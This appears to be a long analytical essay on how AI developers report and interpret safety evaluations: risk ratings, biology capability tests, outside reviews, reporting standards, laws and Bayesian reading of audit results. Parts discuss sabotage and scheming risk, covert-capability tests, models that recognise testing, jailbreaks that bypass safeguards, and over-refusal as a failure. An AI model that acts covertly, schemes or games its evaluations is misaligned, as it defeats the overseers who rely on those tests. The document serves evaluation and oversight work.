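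Developers keep some results private. Anthropic tracks how much AI speeds up its own research and said in July that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its progress. It said it publishes "limited amounts on these internal measures for competitive reasons". That reason is understandable, but the limited disclosure prevents most readers from checking one of the two findings on which Anthropic based its conclusion about automated research.

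### From "very low" to "low"

Developers also condense a whole assessment into a word or two. Anthropic does this for alignment risk, the risk that its models' own misaligned actions contribute to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic kept the words "very low" for several more capable models, even when it judged that the risk had risen. It described the risk as "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6 and "very low, but higher than for previous models" for Mythos Preview.

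Opus 5 received the same rating on 24 July. Anthropic argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, then its most capable public model, and did not appear to have more worrying alignment properties. Tests of Opus 5's ability to act covertly gave Anthropic no reason to be less confident than before. Anthropic therefore saw no reason to think the risk had increased.

Three weeks later, on 14 August, Anthropic published a new Risk Report that raised its estimate from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The estimate is also "low" in the September card for Mythos 5.1. The statement there concerns "our models" in general, so it seems to cover Opus 5 as well.

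Anthropic said it raised the rating to "low" because it had become more uncertain after disclosing incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. It did so "even though we believed our arguments likely still supported a lower risk designation", in this case "very low". The "low" rating therefore probably reflects Anthropic's doubts about whether its arguments were good enough as much as it reflects the models themselves.

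It is harder to say what test results would have changed the rating. Some of Mythos 5.1's results were less favourable than those of earlier models. It was the first model to outperform Mythos Preview on Anthropic's tests of covert capability, scoring 1.6 to 2.1 times as high on one test, though no higher on another. It did slightly worse than Opus 5 on Anthropic's automated audit for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's staff had also used it for less time than they had used Mythos 5 when the August report appeared, so the evidence about its alignment was somewhat weaker. Anthropic judged that neither the covert-capability results nor the shorter period of use significantly weakened its case, and that nothing in the alignment results implied more risk than Mythos 5 had posed.

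Disclosed incidents changed the rating, but moderately worse test results did not. Giving incidents more weight is defensible, since an incident is usually closer than a test score to the outcome people fear. But the parts of the two cards that explain the ratings do not state in advance how bad a test result would have to be to change the rating, so readers can't tell whether any result could have done so.

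The words are also imprecise, because neither explanation attaches a probability to "low" or "very low". The change could mean a move from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, or from 2% to 3%, and these would call for very different reactions. Even careful writers mix the words up. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the summary of the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had called the alignment risk "low" where the main text had "very low". METR's review of the 2025 pilot report also used both terms for a single risk, "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body.

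### Do developers explain why strong scores are reassuring?

In June 2025, Stein-Perlman complained mainly about the step from scores to conclusions. OpenAI had reported four biology tests of its model o3. It noted that the first was close to saturation, and o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to make known biological threats. According to Stein-Perlman, it did not explain how it had reached this conclusion or what results would have changed its mind.

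Stein-Perlman found similar gaps elsewhere. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" in making dangerous weapons. It published the model's results on six multiple-choice tests but no human scores for comparison. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests mattered. When reporting on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had called one biology test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. Stein-Perlman writes that it later reported that the Claude 4 models were below the threshold on that test, without mentioning the earlier judgement.

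He objects that an argument is missing, and that objection can hold even where the developers' conclusions were correct. Judging by the later laboratory trial, OpenAI may well have been right about o3, but its readers could not tell whether it had a good reason for its conclusion.

One commenter discussing the essay defended the companies' high thresholds, arguing that current tests do not require long-term memory or continual learning and so make models look more useful than they are in real work. If that is right, a strong score is weak evidence either way, and the developer needs other evidence.

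Anthropic has since moved some way towards the sort of explanation Stein-Perlman wanted. In the September 2026 card, it set a threshold for notable capability on each automated biology test and treated the strong scores as evidence that Mythos 5.1 may have crossed CB-1. For CB-2, it listed the weaknesses it considered disqualifying: the model rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes misrepresented published findings, and gave precise estimates without hedging. Readers can disagree with particular steps in this explanation.

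It is still unclear what would have led Anthropic to the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5.1 passed the mark for notable capability on both automated tests relevant to CB-2, but Anthropic regards success on them as necessary but not sufficient for the dangerous ability, so even a perfect score would not have settled the matter. A planning exercise with biologists gave a more ambiguous result. Five teams, two with plant pathologists and three with general microbiologists, planned a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Each team had help from specialists in using language models. The plant pathology teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the microbiology teams' plans, and the best microbiology team beat one plant pathology team on every measure.

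Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, while the specialists kept a modest edge. The exercise seems too limited to decide whether the model is beginning to replace specialists, even though the result could be read that way. It involved only five teams, the task was defensive, and ordinary specialists are not among the handful of world leaders in the CB-2 definition. Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends mostly on the reviewers' descriptions of the model's weaknesses.

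### When a new model inherits an old assessment

The May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 drew a different criticism. Anthropic concluded in the card that the model did not advance beyond Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model, and that catastrophic risks from releasing it remained low with current safeguards. A reader who reviewed the card in June argued that this kind of reassurance went beyond the evidence. The reader praised the card's openness and did not claim that Opus 4.8 was unsafe.

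Part of this criticism is about the comparison with Mythos Preview. A new model should inherit an older model's assessment only if it is no more dangerous in any way that matters, yet Opus 4.8 outperformed Mythos Preview on two of the biology tests. This is fairly weak evidence against Anthropic, because two equally capable models will each score higher on some tests by chance. But it suggests that an overall ranking is not enough, and that Anthropic needed to explain why those two results did not matter.

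The critic also objected to the choice of judges. Claude Opus 4.7, the model's immediate predecessor, summarised the new model's training records and graded how well it followed Anthropic's principles for its behaviour. A version of Opus 4.7 also ran some of the audits. Anthropic checked whether the judge gave higher marks to work labelled as Claude's, which could reveal favouritism but not flaws that both models overlook. Outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, reduced this problem by running their own evaluations, though on fewer scenarios. Having people or another company's model regrade a sample would be a more direct check.

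Anthropic used a similar comparison in July. Because it judged that Opus 5 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos 5, it ran only automated biology tests and skipped expert red-teaming and trials with people. But Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better on those tests, so Anthropic needed other grounds for calling it the weaker model in biology. Its main example was a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan the design of 30 proteins that would bind to one protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its single run. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and nothing in a second, where it produced no output for the last eight hours.

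The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, did not accept this as evidence of lower risk, because a competent user would intervene or try again rather than watch a model idle for eight hours. This seems right, since three unattended runs are weak evidence of what a capable person could achieve with the model, though they are better evidence of how well the two models work alone.

Anthropic's next card, for Mythos 5.1, had more evidence. Anthropic brought back expert red-teaming, and several biology experts who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than Mythos 5. The card also added a section on possible blind spots in Anthropic's automated audit. Anthropic may have had its own reasons for these changes, since Mythos 5.1 was more capable and Anthropic's rules call for more effort at the frontier. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi, who had at first been sceptical of the company's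 periodic Risk Reports, wrote that the August 2026 edition disclosed a lot that Anthropic did not have to reveal, some of it alarming.

### What outside reviewers accept

Outside reviewers can see evidence that the public cannot, and can judge an argument separately from its conclusion. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), reviewers read the unredacted report and internal evidence, interviewed key employees, and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. They then graded each major claim on its reasoning and information, and said whether they agreed with it.

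METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 posed very little risk of this kind, and agreed about all nine routes to catastrophe that the report considered. It had more doubts about the general claims behind these conclusions. It fully accepted that Opus 4 was unreliable on highly complex tasks, but only "mostly" agreed that the model could not reliably hide what it was doing on such tasks and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR thought Anthropic might be overconfident about the model's tendencies, but not enough to overturn the conclusion.

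METR also questioned individual pieces of evidence. Anthropic had cited Opus 4's weakness against jailbreaks as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans. METR replied that this was barely evidence, since a capable model can also be easy to manipulate. METR wanted Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. Stein-Perlman made a similar complaint, but METR's reviewers had seen far more of the case.

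METR's review changed the report. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three and nine, some of them new. At METR's request, Anthropic described more of its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor. Anthropic (2025) says that the edits after review clarified the situation and did not introduce new safeguards. METR based part of its agreement on Opus 4's limited abilities and on experience with previous models, so its verdict gives less support as models improve.

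METR was less satisfied with a later case. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion", though the conclusion could still be true. By August Anthropic had changed its rating of this risk to "low". Anthropic explains in the September card that it had become less confident because its most concrete tests had saturated and there were early signs that AI might be speeding up research.

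A reviewer may also decide that the evidence cannot support a verdict. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reportedly gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model's awareness of being tested made the results too hard to interpret. If so, Apollo's decision should not count as approval or as a warning.

Readers also need to know what question the reviewer was answering. In the summary of the September card, Anthropic described METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 as "consistent with" its own low estimate of the risk from automated research. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But it called its assessment preliminary and said it had not tried to verify whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds. METR had ten working days of access to the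 model and ran a few tests of its own. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR's judgement is a useful second opinion, but it should count for less than a separate set of results would because it rests on largely the same evidence.

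## What should a report disclose about an unvalidated test, and what does the law require?

Readers of a system card can judge a test only from what the developer writes about it. Outside reviewers often depend on the developer too, as METR did when it assessed Mythos 5.1. Several groups have therefore proposed lists of what a report should contain. One is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability.

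### What STREAM asks for

STREAM began as a checklist by one member of the group. Three others each wrote their own extended version, and the group merged these and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six categories:

- Threat relevance (3 criteria): which danger the test concerns, which scores would show that a model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and an example question with an answer.
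- Test construction, grading and scoring (9): how many questions there were and in what format, how the answer key was made and checked, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed.
- Model elicitation (3): the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, and how testers tried to get its best performance.
- Model performance (3): a mean or maximum score, its uncertainty, and results under other conditions.
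- Baseline performance (5): human scores and how testers obtained them, or another comparison and the reason for using it.
- Results interpretation (5): the overall conclusion, what would overturn it, predictions for the near future, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements among them.

A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting all of it. For the criterion on the number of questions, the minimum is to state how many the model answered. If the model answered only part of a longer test, the report must also give the length of the original and explain how testers chose the part they used to earn the full point. No test is scored on all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives, such as describing the human graders or describing the automatic one.

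Two of the criteria come close to covering a test's validity. A developer must say why the test is a suitable measure of the ability and note any major limitations. It must also say which scores would be strong evidence that the ability is present or absent, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary multiple-choice test on which novices score 60%. Answering the questions is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% very likely lacks the dangerous ability. A higher score is only minor evidence that the model has it, so more tests are needed.

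But a developer can get full marks without any validation evidence. In another example, the developer justifies its test by citing consultants who often describe troubleshooting as a necessary step towards a weapon. That may be a good reason to try the test, but nobody has checked it against an outcome. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that STREAM grades the reporting and not the test, so a clear report of a badly flawed test can comply fully. It would be a small change to add a criterion for stating what evidence of validity exists and what is missing.

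### How three reports compared with the standard

Two months later, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the entry independently, and all three then settled disagreements. The researchers sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They counted 23 criteria in STREAM, apparently because they treated alternative criteria as a single criterion.

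Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more of the three reports, and eight of those were met fully. No report met the other seven. These totals take the best entry for each criterion from any of the reports, so they don't describe any single report. Individual entries met fewer criteria. OpenAI's entry for ProtocolQA met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, while its entry for a set of long-form questions on biological risk met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best entry met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's best met 5 of 19.

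Reed and colleagues note that none of the reports contained example questions, full details of elicitation, or the conditions under which the developer would abandon its conclusion. Without example questions, a score can be almost meaningless. Anthropic reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the questions required a model to recall facts or to plan.

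Other omissions concealed a difference between models. On a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model chooses one answer, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have followed this recommendation, because SecureBio published it after OpenAI's report, but a warning that the easier format might hide an improvement would have helped readers.

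Reed and colleagues added the human scores missing from Google DeepMind's report and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of human experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. The humans had taken a harder version of one of the six. Readers of the original report would have learned only that the model was somewhat better than earlier Gemini models.

All three reports came out before STREAM, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were unusually detailed. The figures are therefore weak evidence of current practice, and they probably make the industry's reporting in 2025 look better than it was.

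### Who ran the test, and has anyone repeated it?

STREAM focuses on the test. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer and colleagues (2025) call for reports to say more about the people who ran it: who they were, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of their work, and who reviewed it. They found that most existing evaluation reports left out the auditors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest.

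METR's recent work shows that a report can briefly disclose its limits and the developer's control over publication. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and that their review is relatively lightweight. They add that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions, and that its comments did not change their conclusions. This is reassuring about the published review, but a right of veto matters even when the developer does not use it, because readers never see the reviews that a developer does block.

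People also tend to leave long forms empty. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by filling in much of the record automatically from public sources. Its system links each score to the exact part of the benchmark and the scoring rule behind it. It then shows whether the record contains enough settings to repeat the run, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether the result is comparable with others. The paper applies the system to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

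At least one setting needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that the system looks for. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported on the same thing, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

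Most of these benchmarks test general ability, and a field can be empty because the software did not find the information, so the percentages do not measure how well developers document safety tests. Still, second measurements are rare and disagree with the first about half the time. A score that nobody else has reproduced needs a wider margin of error than the one printed, and a report should say whether anyone has tried to reproduce it.

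*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from ISED, the Canadian ministry that houses the country's AI safety institute, covers the margin of error reported with a score. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 89%. ISED warns that a second model with 87 correct answers may be no better, since the intervals overlap. This is a good warning, but because both models answered the same questions, comparing their results question by question can reveal a real difference even when the intervals overlap.

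This kind of interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling the questions, so it cannot replace a statement about the test's validity.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) gives a developer's recommendations. Anthropic uses "safety evaluation" narrowly, for tests of whether a model's responses make harm more or less likely, and excludes tests of specific capabilities. The document's main addition is that refusing can also be a failure. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports Anthropic's point that a model could refuse every question about suicide and do well on a test that counts refusals, while failing people who need support. Anthropic therefore wants developers to measure how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones. It also wants tests to use longer conversations, because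 a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth.

A report that gives a "99% safe" score should state what the developer counted as unsafe and how many messages each conversation had, because the score means little without those details. After its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many tests that give models internet access. That is sensible, but agents may do worse without the internet, so a developer that makes such a change should say so next to any comparison with older scores.

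Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for a $5 million grant programme, tells outside researchers to state exactly what they are measuring, cite the evidence for it and note any gaps in that evidence. It would make sense to ask developers for the same information about their tests of weapons capability.

### The set-up can decide the score

On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in the other. The difference between the set-ups was the harness, which is the software that passes information to a model, carries out its actions and manages its memory.

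The lower score, 62.7%, came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. ARC Prize treats this score as the one to compare with other models. The higher score came from its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", which is true only of the higher score.

Harnesses also matter for safety tests, though ARC-AGI-3 is not one. OpenAI has observed that a model may finish a task in a harness that preserves its state and retries failed actions, yet never complete it in a simpler harness. The choice of harness can therefore determine whether a dangerous ability shows up in a test. OpenAI recommends choosing the harness to suit the claim being made, and reporting different evidence for different claims.

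Readers should use Astra's Standard score to judge whether it is better than a rival, and the higher score to judge what it can do with good tools. If the test had measured hacking ability, a developer that published only 62.7% as an upper bound would have badly understated the danger.

### Results with and without safeguards

A model can score low on a dangerous task either because it cannot do the task or because it refuses. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) argues that developers should report results both before and after they add safeguards. The results before show how much harm could follow if someone bypassed the safeguards, for instance with a jailbreak or by stealing the model, and the results after show how much of the model's ability an ordinary user can reach.

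Bowen and colleagues demonstrated this on four models that are now old. On questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75%, so this test alone would have made them look equally worrying. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with 50% of them, and o1 with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, so a report that gave only compliance rates would have put it in the same group as o1. But Gemini scored only 45% on the chemistry questions, so a user would gain less if its safeguards failed than if o1's did.

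Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they used chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. Their capability scores are therefore only an approximation. The developers could have measured capability directly.

How hard testers tried to break the safeguards also matters. A 95% refusal rate on plainly worded requests does not predict the rate against a determined attacker. For models whose weights anyone can download, the result without safeguards matters most, because users can retrain the model to stop refusing and the developer cannot recall it.

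### A specimen entry

The table below describes LabFault, an invented test of an invented model, Model X. It shows the kind of evidence a developer might realistically have soon after building a test.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | From a written account, Model X can work out why a laboratory experiment failed about as well as a specialist can. The developer makes no claim from this score about whether Model X can help a novice succeed in a laboratory. |
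| What the test measured | Short written diagnoses of 120 unpublished accounts of failed experiments on harmless organisms. Model X got 82 right (68%). |
| Elicitation | The developer tested a version trained not to refuse, with web search and a tool for running code, and gave it one attempt per account. On 40 randomly chosen accounts, letting the model make five attempts and pick its best raised the number right from 27 to 31, so 68% is not a ceiling. |
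| Safeguards | In a separate test, the public version blocked 190 of 200 plainly worded requests for similar help with dangerous viruses (95%). Nobody has yet tested it with jailbreaks. |
| Human comparison | Fifteen specialists with doctorates each diagnosed 24 accounts from their own field, with four hours and the internet but no AI. They averaged 55%. People graded their answers. |
| Grader agreement | An AI model graded Model X's answers. Two specialists jointly regraded a random 60. They agreed with the AI grader on 50 (83%; Cohen's kappa 0.62), but it had passed 7 of the 21 answers that they failed. |
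| Uncertainty | The 95% interval is 60% to 76%, allowing only for the choice of accounts. Correcting for the lenient grader would lower the score to about 63%. |
| Validation still missing | Nobody has repeated a failed experiment using Model X's advice. No evidence links LabFault scores to novices' success. Scientists wrote the accounts, and novices may describe their failures less well. |
| Decision affected | The developer kept its strictest biological safeguards on Model X. It would not have relaxed them because of a low score. |
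| What would change the reading | The developer will drop the comparison with specialists if they match or beat Model X when the same people grade both. It has planned a trial with novices, and will stop treating high scores as a warning about them if the trial rules out a 50% increase in rescued experiments. |

The correction for lenient grading comes from the 60 regraded answers. The AI grader passed 43 of them, and the specialists also passed 36 of those (84%). The AI grader failed the other 17, but the specialists passed 3 of those (18%). If the same rates hold for the whole test, the corrected score is 0.68 × 0.84 + 0.32 × 0.18, or about 63%.

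A shorter report might have said only that Model X scored 68% and specialists 55%. That would be accurate but misleading, because people graded the specialists while a more lenient AI grader graded the model. Correcting for this lowers the model's score to 63% and its lead from 13 points to 8, and an interval around 63% would include 55%. So the evidence supports saying that the model did about as well as a specialist, but not that it did better.

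The last row is probably the hardest to write, and none of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined had an equivalent. A developer has to name in advance a specific result that could realistically happen and would count against its own interpretation. A promise to reconsider "if new evidence emerges" is too vague to commit it to anything.

This entry is longer than a line in a table of scores, but a careful evaluator would already have most of the information. A developer could write the full version only for tests that affect a decision and a shorter one for the rest.

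### What does the law require?

The EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require some account of risk assessments. None explicitly requires a developer to disclose that a test is unvalidated, though the EU Code comes closest.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. Developers can show that they comply by signing and following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to carry out evaluations with high scientific and technical rigour, which includes external validity, internal validity (the result is sound within the test) and reproducibility.

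Signatories must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks and explain how the developer ran and scored the tests, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human baselines where these apply. The developer must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when fully elicited. Finally, it must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that explanation no longer hold.

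This covers much of the specimen entry, including parts that the 2025 reports lacked. An official who received such a report could often work out that nobody had validated a test. But the Code sets validity as a standard for every evaluation and does not require the developer to state how far each one meets it. This could discourage candour, because a signatory that writes "we have not shown that this test predicts anything outside the test" is close to admitting that it has not followed the Code, even though for biological attacks nobody could have shown it. The AI Office would probably learn more if reports had an explicit place to record missing validation and developers faced no penalty for using it honestly.

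The public sees less, because signatories publish a summary of the report only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive material.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A one-paragraph summary with no human scores, grader agreement or statement about validity could satisfy these duties.

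SB 53 may still cover some unvalidated tests through its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer wrote that its tests had shown that a model could not help make a weapon, when its own staff had concluded that the tests could not show this. The statement looks misleading, but the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that had never examined its test's validity might be able to rely on this exception, while one that had found a problem and kept quiet would find it harder. The exception therefore gives developers some reason not to examine their tests' validity too closely.

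New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. Those records would have given outside researchers the means to investigate a test's validity, though developers would not have had to make a statement about it. Later amendments brought the Act close to California's law. It requires developers to publish a framework and reports on new models, but does not appear to require them to say which of their tests remain unvalidated.

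State duties may not last, since a federal law could override them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi discusses a leaked draft federal bill from Anthropic that would have overridden much state law. Partly for that reason, thezvi thinks the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing.

### What can a developer keep secret?

Full disclosure would sometimes be dangerous. A test of whether a model can help make a weapon may contain correct instructions for making one, and a collection of successful jailbreaks shows readers how to misuse the model. Withholding this material is clearly justified, but the rest of the report need not be secret.

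A developer can show what a question was like without revealing its content. An example from McCaslin and colleagues has the pathogen's name, the genetic targets and the laboratory steps blacked out. Readers can still see that the question asks for a detailed protocol and a way to check whether it worked, and that it was of about average difficulty for the test. These details reveal a lot about what a high score would mean while giving an attacker almost no information.

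If test questions leak into a model's training data, its score can rise without any increase in ability. ISED recommends keeping some questions private and comparing scores on the private and public ones, since a much higher score on the public ones suggests a leak. The private share has to be large, because a developer could train on new questions modelled on the published ones. Reed and colleagues think even a single published example is valuable to readers, and publishing one question out of hundreds should barely affect the score.

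However, a private test is hard for outsiders to correct. If ten of its answers are wrong, or half its questions concern a technique that no attacker would use, only the people with access can find out. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer show withheld details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. The statement should specify what the body did, because "an independent expert reviewed this evaluation" could mean reading a description of the test, inspecting the questions or regrading the answers.

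Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its assessments. This should help catch errors that a public report would not reveal. The public benefits only to the extent that METR is free to publish unwelcome findings, so the terms on vetoes and redactions are as important as the access.

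ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer itself, which needs to know about every weakness to fix it. This works well for the most difficult case, a gap in a test of safeguards. If a developer announced that it had never tested its safeguards against requests in a particular language, it would be telling attackers where to start. It could instead tell the public that its tests covered only some languages, and give the list of languages to a government institute.

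Developers can disclose most gaps in a test's validation without helping an attacker. An attacker gains nothing from learning that a grader agreed with experts 83% of the time, that a test had 120 questions, or that nobody has compared its scores with laboratory results. Commercial secrecy is also a weak reason to withhold these facts, since they would not help a competitor build a better model. A developer may have good reasons to withhold the questions, but it can nearly always say how much it knows about whether they measure the right thing.

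## How much should an unvalidated result change what we believe?

A reader with a complete report still has to decide how much more or less to worry about the model. For a test that either raises an alarm or comes back clean, Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the answer from three numbers: the chance, before testing, that the model has the flaw (the prior), the test's detection rate and its false alarm rate. The updated chance that the model has the flaw is the prior multiplied by the chance that a flawed model would produce the result, divided by the overall chance of that result from flawed and sound models together.

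With p for the prior, d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate:

chance of a flaw after a clean result = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

chance of a flaw after an alarm = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

Doctors use the same rule to interpret diagnostic tests. They call the detection rate "sensitivity" and one minus the false alarm rate "specificity". *The information mismatch, and how to fix it* (2025) gives a version in which all three numbers depend on the patient's characteristics. For AI evaluations, they likewise depend on the model's characteristics, since a test may catch one kind of flaw easily and another hardly ever.

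### An invented case

Suppose that the prior chance of a serious flaw is 5%, and that a test flags 90% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones. Among 1,000 models, 50 would have the flaw, and the test would flag 45 of them. It would also flag 95 of the 950 sound models. Of the 140 flagged models, 45 (32%) would have the flaw, compared with five (0.6%) of the 860 that pass.

| Detection rate | Chance of a flaw after a clean result | Chance of a flaw after an alarm |
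|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% | 32% |
| 30% | 3.9% | 14% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% |

A test with a 10% detection rate flags flawed and sound models equally often, so its results should not change what we believe about a model. A developer could truthfully write "our audit found no serious flaws" about any of these three tests.

Even with the best of these tests, an alarm is more likely to be false than true, because most models have no serious flaw. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a more extreme example. If a disease affects one person in 100,000 and a test for it is wrong once in 10,000 uses, someone who tests positive has only a 9% chance of having the disease. An alarm that raises the chance of a serious flaw from 5% to 32% would still justify a lot of further investigation.

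Anyone who relies on a clean result mainly needs to know the test's detection rate, while anyone who acts on an alarm needs to know its false alarm rate. If the false alarm rate of the best test fell from 10% to 1%, the chance of a flaw after an alarm would rise from 32% to 83%, but the chance of a flaw after a clean result would barely change. Developers should report the two rates together, because lowering the threshold for an alarm usually raises both. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) concludes that a detection rate quoted without its false alarm rate does not carry over to another setting.

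People will disagree about the prior, but they can still agree on how much a result should change the odds. A clean result multiplies the odds of a flaw by (1 − d)/(1 − f), where d is the test's detection rate and f is its false positive rate. For the best test, d is 0.9 and f is 0.1, so the odds fall ninefold. Someone who began with a 20% probability of a flaw would end at 2.7%.

Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* applies this reasoning to scheming, in which a model deliberately tries to subvert its developer's safety measures. The essay starts from a 20% prior and sets as its target a test that would block 95% of schemers and 10% of other models. The chance that a model is a schemer and gets deployed anyway would then be about 1%. Passing the test would lower the odds of scheming about 18-fold, leaving a 1.4% chance. According to the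 essay, searching for bad behaviour might plausibly lower the odds by a factor of two, and a factor of ten would be very hard to reach. A factor of two would leave an 11% chance of scheming.

### What if nobody knows the detection rate?

Suppose a method found 8 of 10 planted flaws. The observed detection rate is 80%, but ten flaws are a small sample. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a way to bound how often a model produces harmful output. For 8 out of 10, the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 97%. In the invented case, the chance of a flaw after a clean result could therefore be anywhere from 0.15% to 3.1%, a twentyfold range.

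To calculate a single probability of a flaw after one clean result, a reader needs only the average of the plausible detection rates. A reader who thought every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely before the study would now have an average of 75%, which gives a 1.4% chance of a flaw. The range is still worth reporting because it shows how much a larger study could change that probability.

Even the wide interval accounts only for chance in which flaws of this kind the researchers planted. It assumes that natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, and there are reasons to doubt this. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model looked for planted flaws in 24 medical prediction models and found 23. The one it missed was the smallest of the flaws that reversed a risk factor's effect. If most natural flaws are subtle, 23 out of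 24 overestimates how often the language model would find them.

An audit's result can also depend on whether the auditors had access to the model's training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that in the 2025 auditing game with a hidden objective, the one team that failed had no such access. A detection rate from auditors who had the training data is a poor guide to what outside reviewers would find without it.

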